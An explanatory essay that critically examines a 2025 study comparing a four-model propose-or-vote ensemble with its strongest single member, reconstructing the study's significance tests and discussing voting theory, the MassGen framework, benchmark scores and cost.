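# Repeated voting among different language models, compared with the strongest single model

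## Voting among language models and what it is compared with

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People mostly use one by typing a question and reading the continuation as an answer. Models from different developers often answer the same question differently, and researchers have tried to use these differences by giving several models the same question and combining their answers. In the simplest method, each model answers alone and a program takes the most common answer. In more complex methods, the models receive each other's answers, revise their own, and vote over several turns until one answer wins.

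In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an elaborate system from four leading models of that year: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They then compared it with each model working alone. The comparison with the strongest model matters most to anyone paying for the system, because a group can beat its average member and still be less accurate than its best one. In that case, using the best model alone would be cheaper and more accurate.

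Here, an agent is one language model run inside a program that lets it answer, read other answers and vote. An ensemble is a set of models, or of samples from one model, whose outputs a program combines into one answer.

### Why one model gives several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same question should produce the same answer every time. More often, the software picks at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. A different token early in a chain of reasoning can change the reasoning that follows.

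Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) turned this variation into a method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model reason step by step, sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question, and kept the most frequent final answer. One question describes a 60-mile bike trip with a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains used different reasoning and both reached the correct answer, 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct chains tend to agree on an answer, while mistaken ones tend to give different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, their method raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each answer by the length-adjusted probability the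 model had given it did no better than plain counting, at 74.1%.

The winning answer needs only a plurality, which means more votes than any other answer, even if that is less than half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right in only 30% of its samples. The right answer still wins if the other 70% are spread over many different wrong answers. But if a model's most frequent answer is wrong, more samples only make the vote more certain to return it. Repeated sampling therefore corrects occasional slips but not consistent misconceptions. The main reason to let different models vote together is that a model with different training might not have the same misconception.

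### Counting, judging and rewriting

The method of Wang and colleagues counts answers and takes the most common one, without any model judging another's work. It can be applied directly to one answer from each of many models instead of many samples from one model. In peer voting, by contrast, each agent reads the candidate answers and votes for the one it rates highest. An agent can vote for a better answer than its own, so an answer that only one agent proposed may win. A wrong answer with a persuasive argument can win in the same way.

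Counting also requires a program that can tell when two answers are the same. That is easy with a number or a letter from A to D, but two essays or summaries will almost never match word for word. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) instead placed eight sampled responses in one prompt and asked the model to pick the most consistent. On GSM8K, where counting is possible, the model's pick did about as well as the count (90.2% against 90.4% with Google's PaLM 2-L), though accuracy fell when the prompt held 16 responses. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with free-text answers, the method raised the share of answers rated truthful from 62.1% under greedy decoding to 67.7%.

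In that experiment, a single model made the choice. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) calls such a model a judge, and lists using a judge, majority voting and consensus (nobody disagrees any longer) as the three usual ways for a group of models to settle on an answer. In peer voting, every agent takes a turn as judge, and their verdicts are added up.

All of these procedures can end in selection, which returns one member's answer unchanged, so the result can't be better than the best candidate. In synthesis, a model writes a new answer from several candidates. This can combine the good parts of incomplete answers, but it can also introduce an error that none of the candidates contained. For free text, a group has to use either peer voting (or its one-voter version, the judge) or synthesis. Tian and colleagues use both peer voting and synthesis.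 The agents vote, and the winning agent then writes the final answer with access to the others' answers and comments, so the reported accuracy reflects both the vote and the rewriting.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting is much older than computers. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published his jury theorem in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the conditions of the original version. There are exactly two options, one of them correct, and every voter picks one. All voters have the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half. They are right or wrong independently of each other, and the majority decides. For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is then

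$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

This probability grows as voters join and approaches 1 as the group becomes very large.

If three voters are each independently right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, almost ten points better than any one of them. A majority of five such voters would be right 94.2% of the time.

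Now suppose one voter is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, still independently. The vote differs from the strong voter's answer only when both weak voters oppose it. The probability that the strong voter is right and they outvote it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the probability that it is wrong and they correct it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The vote is therefore right 90 − 14.4 + 3.6 = 79.2% of the time, which is better than the average voter's 70% but 10.8 points below the best voter's 90%. The vote would match the strong voter only if the other two were each right 75% of the time.

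The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. One remedy is to give better voters more weight, but this requires knowing beforehand who they are. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) has an example with five voters in which a simple majority does worse than the most competent voter. A weighted vote that gives the two most competent voters 1/3 each and the other three 1/9 each does better than that voter, because the weaker three then matter only when the top two disagree.

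Wang and colleagues found the same problem with real models. Besides sampling PaLM repeatedly, they combined its answers by vote with those of two weaker models, Google's LaMDA-137B and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 56.5% alone, LaMDA 17.1% and GPT-3 14.6%, while the vote among all three scored 33.3%. PaLM and LaMDA as a pair scored 36.9%, almost exactly the midpoint of their separate scores. Any two voters will score the midpoint on average if their disagreements are settled at random, so a vote between two models cannot be expected to beat the better one.

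The other condition that easily fails is independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that secret ballots do not guarantee it, because voters who never communicate may still share misleading evidence or a way of looking at the problem. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers that ran on the same underlying model with different inputs sorted speakers at city council meetings with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94.3% of the time, but it was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point more than the best classifier. Using models from different developers does not restore independence either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent voters.

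### Four yardsticks

Whether a group of models succeeds depends on what it is compared with, and papers in this field use at least four standards, often without specifying which. The vote among PaLM, LaMDA and GPT-3 shows how much these standards can differ.

The lowest baseline for a vote is the average accuracy of its members. The three models averaged 29.4%, and their vote improved on that with 33.3%. The next baseline is the strongest single model, meaning the member with the highest accuracy on the task when run alone. That was PaLM, which scored 56.5%, 23 points above the vote.

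A more demanding standard is to sample the group's best model repeatedly at equal cost. Four models take at least four times as many calls as one, and the same money could buy several samples from the strongest. Wang and colleagues' 74.4% for PaLM alone gives some indication of how this comparison might turn out, but the costs were not equal, because PaLM was sampled 40 times per question and the vote used three answers.

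Oracle accuracy is the share of questions on which at least one member is right. A perfect selector would reach this accuracy, so no method of selecting among the members' answers can exceed it. Tian and colleagues put it at 95.5% for their four agents on one set of science questions. On multiple-choice questions, oracle accuracy can overstate what selection could achieve, because it counts lucky guesses. Four agents choosing at random among four options would include the right answer 68% of the time, but a selector would have no basis for picking it.

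When all the agents in a group run on the same model, the average member and the best member are essentially the same, so comparing the vote with either gives much the same result. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of reaching a group decision using groups of this kind. All the agents in any one discussion ran on the same version of Meta's Llama 3, with different expert roles written into their prompts. Such an experiment can show what a voting procedure adds to one model, but not whether different models help each other.

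Researchers usually identify the strongest model in a group by running every model on the test questions and taking the highest score, which is partly due to luck. Tian and colleagues measured 85.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.4% for Grok 4 and 84.8% for GPT-5 on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each gap is about one question, so a second run could easily have reordered the three. If three models all had a true accuracy of 85%, chance would typically move each score by about 2.5 points, and the highest of the three would overstate the true accuracy by about two points on average (less if the models tend to fail on the same questions).

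A cleaner procedure would choose the best model on one set of questions and score it on another. Otherwise the comparison is slightly unfair to the group, because no user could have known in advance which model would win. Tian and colleagues similarly argue that their system has the advantage of needing no prior knowledge of which model is best. The comparison can also favour the group, if researchers try several voting rules on the test questions and compare only the most successful one with the single model.

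### Three benchmarks

Tian and colleagues used three sets of test questions, which differ in how far they allow answer counting.

GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be "Google-proof", or hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that in the main collection of 448 questions, people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled outsiders scored 34% after more than half an hour of web access on average. The Diamond set keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Scoring depends only on the chosen option, so answers are easy to count.

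IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts around 25 kinds of instruction that a simple program can check, such as writing at least 400 words, using no commas or answering entirely in JSON, a data format. The program does not assess the quality of the text. Accuracy can be measured in four ways, by counting either single instructions followed or prompts whose instructions were all followed, and by checking either strictly or loosely. The loose check also accepts a response that passes once formatting asterisks, the first line or the last line are removed, so an opening pleasantry does not make it fail. Occasionally it accepts a response that broke an instruction, for instance when deleting a line brings an overlong text under its word limit. The same GPT-4 responses scored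 76.9% by whole prompts under the strict check and 85.4% by single instructions under the loose one. Tian and colleagues report the second, more lenient measure. The responses are free text, so matching answers cannot be counted, and agents have to judge by reading what a program could check exactly.

*MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tests reasoning over stories, some about a thousand words long. Sprague, Ye and colleagues first chose the facts that determine the answer, then had GPT-4 break them into smaller clues and write a story around them. The 756 items are 250 murder mysteries with two suspects, 256 stories in which the reader must work out where a character would look for an object that others may have moved, and 250 problems of assigning three people to two tasks. Random guessing would get 50%, about 25% and 33% of these right, respectively, or roughly 36% overall. The questions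 are multiple-choice, and Tian and colleagues marked an answer correct if it gave the number of the correct option.

Sprague and colleagues also had three people answer each item in a sample. The human majority was right on 94.1% of the murder mysteries, 95.0% of the object stories and 100% of the team problems, while individual annotators averaged 92.1%, 90.0% and 95.1%. The researchers took this as a sign that voting corrects lapses of attention. But the highest-scoring individual in each category matched the majority's score.

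## How the propose-or-vote protocol works

Tian and colleagues describe their procedure formally in an appendix. A coordinating program, which they call the orchestrator, gives every agent the same question. It records each agent's current answer, whether it has voted and for whom, and whether it must restart its turn. The agents work asynchronously, so a fast agent may submit an answer while the others are still writing.

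### Two permitted actions

At each step, an agent must either submit a new answer or vote for an existing one, giving a reason for the vote. The orchestrator rejects a response that does both or neither. An agent that finds a mistake in an otherwise good answer must therefore either vote for it as written or submit a corrected version as a competing answer.

Each agent has one current answer, and a new answer replaces the old one. So four agents have at most four candidates to choose from, and an agent that replaces a right answer with a wrong one takes its right answer off the ballot.

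Whenever an agent submits a new answer, the orchestrator cancels all votes and restarts the other agents with the updated set of answers. Voting ends once every agent has submitted at least one answer and has voted since the last restart.

Every model must answer at least once, but this rule does not make the answers independent. Agents do not wait for one another, and every answer, including the first, triggers a restart, so a slow agent may read a fast agent's answer before finishing its own. Kaesberg and colleagues tested a stricter rule in their groups of identical models, requiring every agent to write a first draft before any contact with the others. This improved results by up to 3.3%. The formal rules of Tian and colleagues do not include this requirement.

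### Choosing the winner

Write *A* for the set of agents, *V*(*a<sub>j</sub>*, *a<sub>i</sub>*) for a vote by agent *a<sub>j</sub>* for the answer of agent *a<sub>i</sub>*, and *r<sub>j</sub>* for the condition that *a<sub>j</sub>* still has a restart pending. The winner is then

$$\text{winner} = \arg\max_{a_i \in A} \sum_{a_j \in A} \mathbb{I}\left[\,V(a_j, a_i) \land \neg r_j\,\right]$$

The symbol 𝕀 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The program counts the valid votes for each agent's answer and picks the agent with the most. The sum includes *a<sub>i</sub>* itself, so an agent's vote for its own answer (a self-vote) counts as much as any other. The formula also gives the weakest model's vote the same weight as the strongest's.

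Tian and colleagues write that the winner needs "the majority of votes", but their formula requires only a plurality. With four voters, the votes can split 4–0, 3–1, 2–2, 2–1–1 or 1–1–1–1, and only the first two splits contain a majority. At 2–1–1, the leader wins with exactly half the votes. The 2–2 and 1–1–1–1 splits are ties, and the program breaks ties in favor of whichever tied agent comes first in the system's configuration. That order is unrelated to the question, but it can affect the comparison with the best member, because the model listed first wins every tie it is part of, whether it is the strongest or the weakest. The formal description does not include the order that the researchers used.

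After the vote, the winning agent receives every agent's current answer, along with the votes and the reasons for each vote. It uses these to write the final answer, which is the only text the user sees.

### One question traced through four agents

Suppose the question is how many times a clock's hour and minute hands form a right angle between noon and midnight. The correct answer is 22. The hour hand moves too, so the minute hand gains only eleven full turns on it in twelve hours, and the hands form a right angle twice in each turn. A tempting wrong answer is 24, which comes from counting two right angles every hour. An invented run with four agents, numbered in the order of the configuration, might go as follows.

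| Actions | What happens | Valid votes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Agents 1, 2 and 4 answer 24. Agent 3 answers 22 but gives no explanation. | None |
| 5–7 | Agent 1 votes for Agent 2, whose text is clearest. Agents 2 and 3 vote for themselves. | Agent 2 has two, Agent 3 has one |
| 8 | Agent 4 compares the answers, notices that the hour hand moves, and submits a new answer of 22 with the full argument. All votes lapse. | None |
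| 9–12 | Agent 1 votes for Agent 4. Agents 2, 3 and 4 vote for themselves. | Agent 4 has two, Agents 2 and 3 have one each |
| 13 | Agent 4 writes the final text. | |

If Agent 4 had voted for Agent 2 at the eighth action instead of restarting the vote with a new answer, the wrong answer, 24, would have won by three votes to one, and the ninth action would have been the final text. Four agents need at least nine actions (four answers, four votes and one final text), because each agent must answer once and only votes cast after the last new answer count. In general, *n* agents need at least 2*n* + 1 actions. The late answer in the example added four actions, one for the answer itself and three to replace the lost votes.

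In the example, the agents vote for each other's texts rather than for the number 22 or 24, so Agents 3 and 4 competed for votes even though they had the same answer. If Agent 1 had voted for itself, all four would have had one vote each, and the tie-break would have chosen Agent 1 and its answer of 24. Even when three of the four agents are right, the wrong answer wins the vote if every agent votes for itself and the wrong agent comes first in the configuration. Counting answers would have picked the right one by three to one. The winner might still correct itself when it writes the final text, because it can see the other answers.

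### What the rules are for, and what they risk

Tian and colleagues introduced the restart to prevent premature consensus. An agent that voted for the best of three answers may prefer a fourth, so the agents have to choose again when the fourth arrives. Restarting discards work, however. When four agents have all answered, each further answer adds one to four actions, depending on how many votes it cancels. This count understates the discarded work because it leaves out whatever the other agents were writing when the restart interrupted them.

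The formal rules do not limit the number of restarts. The orchestrator records the start time, the total number of tokens, and whether and why it has stopped an agent. It can apparently cut an agent off, but the description gives no time limit, token limit or maximum number of answers. The description also does not explain how a run ends after the orchestrator has stopped an agent, since that agent's answer leaves the ballot but the rule for ending the vote still requires votes from all agents. Whether a run finishes in reasonable time therefore depends largely on how readily the models stop revising and vote. Long runs waste money and may also worsen the results, since more rounds of discussion before the vote lowered performance in the experiments of Kaesberg and colleagues.

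The ban on duplicate answers removes one cause of endless runs. An agent that agrees with an existing answer can't resubmit it and cancel everyone's votes, so it has to vote. But the description does not define a duplicate. The ban can hardly apply to the chosen option on a multiple-choice question, since four good models will often choose the same one. If it applies only to identical text, an agent can resubmit an existing answer in different words and cancel up to three votes.

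The program can show the candidates under anonymous labels such as "agent_1" or the models' real names. Anonymous labels are meant to make voters judge the text rather than the reputation of the model that wrote it, but a model might still recognise its own or another model's writing by its style. Tian and colleagues tested both kinds of label, and also varied whether agents could see votes as they came in.

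The last step, in which the winner may use the other answers to fix its own, has the weakest safeguards. The agents do not vote on the final version, and the winner can change the answer they voted for. On a science question, it could abandon the correct option because of a losing agent's argument. On an instruction-following task, adding material from the other answers could put the text over its word limit or introduce a comma when the instructions forbid commas.

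### MassGen

The protocol closely matches that of MassGen (2026), a public framework for running several agents on one task. Chi Wang, a co-author of the paper, works on MassGen. The framework logs events called "new_answer", "vote" and "restart", which are the same actions as in the paper. Its code has been hosted under the account name Leezekun, which fits co-author Zekun Li, and its roadmap lists a contributor called qidanrui, which fits co-author Danrui Qi. The experiments very probably ran on a 2025 version of MassGen, but this evidence doesn't show exactly which one.

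In MassGen's documentation from May 2026, the central rule is still in place. Each agent chooses between giving a new answer and voting, until all have voted. The agent with the most votes then presents the final answer. The developers have added many limits and checks around this rule, most of them meant to address the weaknesses described above.

Before the current design, an early version of MassGen let users limit the running time and the number of debate rounds, and set a level of agreement below which the debate continued. Version 0.0.8 of the later framework added a time limit for the whole run. Users can now also cap the number of new answers, per agent and in total, although MassGen sets no cap by default. One suggested configuration allows two answers per agent and eight overall. If four agents all answer before anyone votes, a run with these caps can take at most 25 actions: eight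 answers, twelve cancelled votes, four valid votes and the final text.

Version 0.1.1 added a way to detect duplicates by measuring token overlap. The "balanced" setting rejects a new answer that shares more than 70% of its tokens with an existing one, and the "strict" setting lowers the threshold to 50%. The default setting, "lenient", doesn't check overlap. Overlap is a crude measure of novelty because a correction that changes one digit in a long derivation shares nearly all its tokens with the original. The strict rule could therefore reject the kind of new answer that restarts are meant to allow.

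Fast agents could submit one revision after another while slower agents were still working, and each revision triggered another restart. In February 2026, version 0.1.49 of MassGen introduced a "fairness gate" to limit this. By default, an agent that is two revisions ahead of the slowest active agent must wait before submitting another. Setting the permitted lead to zero makes the agents advance in step. Version 0.1.7 had already changed restarts so that an agent could interrupt the others with a better answer without making them start over.

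The developers have also changed how agents judge answers. Users can choose how strict voters are about accepting an existing answer, and version 0.1.49 added a checklist that voters can apply to each candidate. Since version 0.1.3, the winner can evaluate its own final text and, if it rejects the text, send the whole group back to work with feedback. This check may catch slips in the rewriting but is less likely to catch a misconception, because the same agent wrote the text.

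Version 0.1.63 added ensembles of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of its work. By default, these helpers do not receive each other's updates while they are writing, and they vote only after all of them have answered. This is close to the independent drafting that Kaesberg and colleagues found helpful, but the main group does not work this way by default.

The release notes, through version 0.1.97 (June 2026), give no accuracy figures for these changes. The framework's developers warn users against giving agents names like "agent1" and "agent2", which may expose their identities during voting. This is probably because the names look almost the same as the anonymous labels meant to replace them.

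## Four models together against each alone on three benchmarks

Tian and colleagues gave every question to each of their four models separately, and then to the four as a group. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | MuSR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.9 | 66.0 | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5 | 84.8 | 87.4 | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| Grok 4 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 67.6 | 79.2 |
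| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.2 | 63.6 | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| The four as a group | 87.4 | 88.0 | 68.3 | 81.2 |

The group came first on GPQA-Diamond by 1.5 points and on IFEval by 0.6. On MuSR it came third, 1.3 points behind Gemini and 0.9 behind GPT-5. It beat its average member on all three benchmarks, by 6.3, 12.6 and 1.0 points.

Tian and colleagues write in their abstract that the group "matches or exceeds the strongest single model and consistently outperforms the others". The second claim is wrong for MuSR, where GPT-5 beat the group without being the strongest model. The first holds there only if the group's score, 1.3 points below the strongest model's, counts as a match.

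### A lead of three questions

On GPQA-Diamond, the four models together answered 173 of 198 questions correctly (87.4%). Alone, Gemini got 170 right, Grok 169, GPT-5 168 and Claude 135. To see whether such gaps could be luck, Tian and colleagues used the exact McNemar test, which compares two methods that have answered the same questions. The test counts only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. If the two methods are equally accurate, each of these questions is as likely to favor one as the other. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the actual one.

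The paper gives p-values without the splits, but anyone can work the splits out. The group had three more right answers than Gemini, so it must have won three more of the disputed questions than it lost. The published p-value is 0.629. A split of 9–6 would give 0.607 and a split of 11–8 would give 0.648. Only 10–7 fits:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{17}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{17} = \frac{2 \times 41{,}226}{131{,}072} \approx 0.629$$

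The group and Gemini were both right on 163 questions and both wrong on 18. The group alone was right on ten, and Gemini alone on seven. If each had been equally likely to win any of those 17 questions, a split at least this uneven would occur 63% of the time. The group would have had to win at least 13 of the 17 for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The same reconstruction gives 11–7 against Grok (p = 0.481) and 12–7 against GPT-5 (p = 0.359), so the group's lead over these two could also be luck. Its 46–8 lead over Claude is very unlikely to be luck, because fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about once in seven million tries.

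A high p-value does not show that the group and Gemini are equally good, because the test may have been too small to find a real difference. A standard formula estimates how many questions would be enough:

$$N \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.086}{0.015^2} \approx 3{,}000$$

Here 0.015 is the 1.5-point gap to be detected, and 0.086 is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two was right (17 of 198). The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of success. GPQA-Diamond has about a fifteenth of the questions needed. If the group were 1.5 points better than Gemini, an experiment of this size would detect it about one time in ten.

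### IFEval and MuSR

GPT-5 was the best single model on IFEval, and the group again led by three prompts. The published accuracies and p-values fit a split of 31–28 (p = 0.795) on 541 prompts. Tian and colleagues say they counted individual instructions, but the splits match the published figures when each whole prompt counts once, so the 88.0% is probably the share of prompts on which the group followed every instruction.

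The other splits on IFEval are 45–27 against Grok, 127–8 against Gemini and 139–7 against Claude. The p-value against Grok is 0.044, just under the threshold. No other comparison with Grok or GPT-5 on the three benchmarks falls below it. The paper contains twelve such tests, so one result this close to the threshold is weak evidence.

The MuSR p-values are inconsistent with the accuracies in the same paper. On all 756 items, the accuracies correspond to 526 right answers for Gemini, 523 for GPT-5, 516 for the group, 511 for Grok and 475 for Claude. The published p-value for the group against GPT-5 is 0.934, which would require an almost even split of the items that only one of them answered correctly. With a gap of seven items, the test can't produce a p-value above about 0.78, and it would reach that only if the group and GPT-5 had never failed on the same item.

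The single models and the group may have answered different numbers of MuSR items. All four single-model scores are multiples of 0.4 percentage points, as they would be on a set of 250 items, the size of two of the benchmark's three parts. No whole number of right answers out of 250 gives the group's 68.3%. This could be a coincidence, and a set of about 250 items would not make the published p-values fit either. Whatever the cause, readers can't rely on the paper's significance tests for MuSR.

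The group's deficit on MuSR is probably not significant either. If the group trailed Gemini by ten items out of 756, the gap would be significant at the 0.05 level only if there were 20 or fewer items that one got right and the other got wrong. That is unlikely, because each got more than 200 items wrong. So there is no good evidence on any of the three benchmarks that the group and the best single model differ in accuracy.

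Averaging the three percentages also favors the group slightly, because it gives the 198 GPQA questions as much weight as the 756 MuSR questions. If the models answered all 756, the group was right on 1,165 of the 1,495 questions and prompts in the three benchmarks, and GPT-5 alone was right on 1,164.

### Right answers that lost

At least one of the four agents had the right answer on 189 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions (95.5%), and the group's final answer was correct on 173 of these. Of the group's 25 errors, 16 were on questions that at least one agent had answered correctly, and nine were on questions that no agent got right. Those 16 questions are more than five times the group's lead over Gemini, which is why Tian and colleagues see so much room for better coordination.

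On 11 of the 16, one agent was right and the other three were wrong, so simply counting the answers would nearly always have failed too. The group could have succeeded only if the voters had recognized the better argument. On the other five, two or more agents were right, so at most two could agree on a wrong option, and counting would have produced a tie at worst. Peer voting therefore lost five answers that counting had at least an even chance of getting right. It may have gained others by electing a lone agent that was right, but the paper does not report how often this happened.

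Tian and colleagues describe one success and one failure in detail. The success was a question about the distance to a quasar, with options of 6, 7, 8 and 9 gigaparsecs (a gigaparsec is about 3.3 billion light years). Claude, the weakest of the four models, first calculated 6. It then saw that one agent had about 6.1 and another about 8.95, and recalculated. Its new answer was 8, which was correct, and three of the four agents ended up choosing that option. Claude made the correction because the other agents disagreed with each other, without any of them having persuaded it. A count of first answers might well have missed the correct option.

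The failure was on a question about how many of six stars a spectrograph at an observatory in Chile could detect in an hour's exposure. The correct answer was two. According to the paper, only Claude noticed that the bright star Canopus would overwhelm the detector, while the other three agents ignored this and answered three. Gemini's answer won the vote. Tian and colleagues conclude that detailed but incorrect analysis misled the voters.

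But the quoted reason for the vote doesn't fit this account. The voter praised Gemini's text for explaining that Polaris is not visible from the site, that two stars are too faint, and that Canopus is too bright. This leaves two of the six stars, and two is the correct answer. Gemini may have reached two and then picked the wrong option, or the voter may have described the text inaccurately. In either case, the error may have been a slip between the reasoning and the chosen letter, and checking that they match would catch it more reliably than another vote.

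On IFEval, the group failed on 65 prompts. The percentages in the paper imply that at least one agent had a passing response for 40 of these, and that two or more did for 22. These losses were easier to avoid than those on GPQA-Diamond, because a group able to run simple checks of length or punctuation could have rejected many of the failing responses before voting.

On MuSR, at least one agent was right on 64% of the items the group got wrong, and in 53% of those cases at least two were. The 64% figure is less informative here than on the other benchmarks because MuSR's murder mysteries have only two suspects, so at least one agent is right whenever the agents disagree.

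### How the same models score elsewhere

The comparison depends on the single-model scores, and two of those look far too low. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, includes IFEval results for three of the four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.8% there, compared with 66.0% in Tian and colleagues' experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88.7%, compared with 63.6%, and Grok 4 scored 92.4%, compared with 84.7%.

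The discrepancy is larger than it looks because the two papers used different measures. *GLM-4.5* reports whole-prompt scores under the strict check, normally the harshest of the benchmark's four measures. Tian and colleagues used the loose check, so their figures ought to be higher. The sampling error on 541 prompts is about two points, too small to explain the difference. Z.ai also had no obvious motive to inflate its competitors' scores, since its own model scored 86.1%, below all three.

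On GPQA-Diamond, the outside figures are much closer to the self-reported ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own tests, measured 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with the self-reported 86.4%. The *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has scores for the other three members. *GLM-4.5* also reports GPQA scores for Gemini and Grok, averaged over eight samples per question, but does not specify the Diamond subset.

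| | GPQA-Diamond, Tian and colleagues | GPQA elsewhere | IFEval, Tian and colleagues | IFEval in *GLM-4.5* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.9 | 84.4 (*GLM-4.5*), 84.8 (Epoch AI) | 66.0 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5 | 84.8 | 85.6 (Vals AI) | 87.4 | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 85.4 | 87.7 (*GLM-4.5*), 88.1 (Vals AI) | 84.7 | 92.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.2 | 69.4, or 75.0 with thinking (Vals AI) | 63.6 | 88.7 |

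Both outside scores for Grok 4 are higher than the group's 87.4%, so a single model's score can change by more than the group's lead when another team runs the test. Because the outside scores come from different prompts and settings, they do not prove that Grok alone would have beaten the group.

Claude's score is close to the one Vals AI measured with the model's "thinking" mode off. In thinking mode, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Vals AI measured 75.0% with the mode on. Tian and colleagues probably ran Claude with it off. If so, turning it on might have raised the score of the group's weakest member by five points or more.

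It is unclear why the IFEval scores are so low, and the paper does not give the prompts or settings for the single-model runs. The program might have cut responses short, or its instructions might have led some models to describe an answer instead of writing it. Opening pleasantries are not the reason, because the loose check allows them.

The paper doesn't provide enough detail to tell whether the same problem affected Gemini and Claude inside the group. If it did, the group performed well, because it matched GPT-5 even though two of its four members failed on more than a third of the prompts. The voters must then have been good at spotting defective responses. If the problem arose only when the models ran alone, the group had at least three members capable of around 90%, and its 88.0% was a poor result. In either case, the group's 22-point lead over Gemini on IFEval is weak evidence of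 what voting adds to a properly configured model.

### Comparisons the experiment left out

Tian and colleagues compared the group only with single models that answered each question once. If the group does better, the reason might be the repeated voting, the use of four different models, or simply the extra computation, and separating these causes would take further comparisons.

Tian and colleagues could also have tried a one-round count of answers. They already had four independent answers to each GPQA-Diamond question from the single-model runs, so taking the most common one, with some rule for ties, would have needed no further calls to any model. If this method had also scored 173, the reading, revising and voting would have added nothing to the score. The same could be done for MuSR, but not for IFEval, where the answers are free text.

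The paper also doesn't compare the protocol with repeated samples from the best single model, Gemini. The protocol takes at least nine actions for four agents, so a fair comparison would have Gemini answer each question about nine times and take the most common answer. No result in the paper shows which method would score higher.

There is also no figure for cost, although the coordinating program keeps a running total of tokens that could have been reported. The prices and average token counts that Vals AI lists for GPQA-Diamond allow a rough estimate. If all tokens are charged at the output price, one answer costs about 16 cents from Grok 4, 8 cents from GPT-5, 3 cents from Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking and 2 cents from an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. One answer from each costs about 29 cents in total, or about three and a half times the cost of GPT-5 alone. That total leaves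 out the revisions, the votes, the final text and the cost of having each agent read the others' answers.

Tian and colleagues also report one score per model and benchmark, without measuring how much it would vary between runs. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from a company that forwards requests to many model providers, includes this variation. Among its models that score between 85% and 86%, the standard deviation ranges from 0.3 to 4.9 points. Repeating the experiment could therefore easily have put Gemini ahead of the group.

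### Choosing a model in advance

The best reply to these objections is Tian and colleagues' point that people who use the group don't have to know in advance which model is strongest. Gemini led on GPQA-Diamond and MuSR, GPT-5 led on IFEval, and the four models together scored close to the leader on each benchmark.

The figures partly support this argument. Using the best model for each benchmark would give an average of 81.0%, and the group averaged 81.2%. Picking one of the four models at random and using it throughout would give an average of 74.6%. A user who knew nothing about the models would therefore gain an average of 6.6 points by using the group, and would avoid the risk of picking a weak model such as Claude.

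Most users have some information, however. They can look at a public leaderboard or try each model on fifty of their own questions. This would not reliably separate Gemini from GPT-5 on GPQA-Diamond, but the choice matters little there because the two differ by only two questions out of 198. GPT-5 was within 1.1 points of the best single model on all three benchmarks. A user who used only GPT-5 would have averaged 80.5%, 0.7 points less than the group, at a fraction of the cost.

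The argument for using the group instead of choosing one model also depends heavily on IFEval, the only benchmark where picking Gemini over GPT-5 would have meant a much lower score. If Gemini had scored the 90.8% reported in *GLM-4.5* there, its average would have been 82.1%, above the group's. Grok's would have been 81.8%. The group might also have scored higher with better-configured members, so these calculations don't show that it would have lost. But they remove most of the evidence that choosing the wrong one of the three leading models lowers scores by much.

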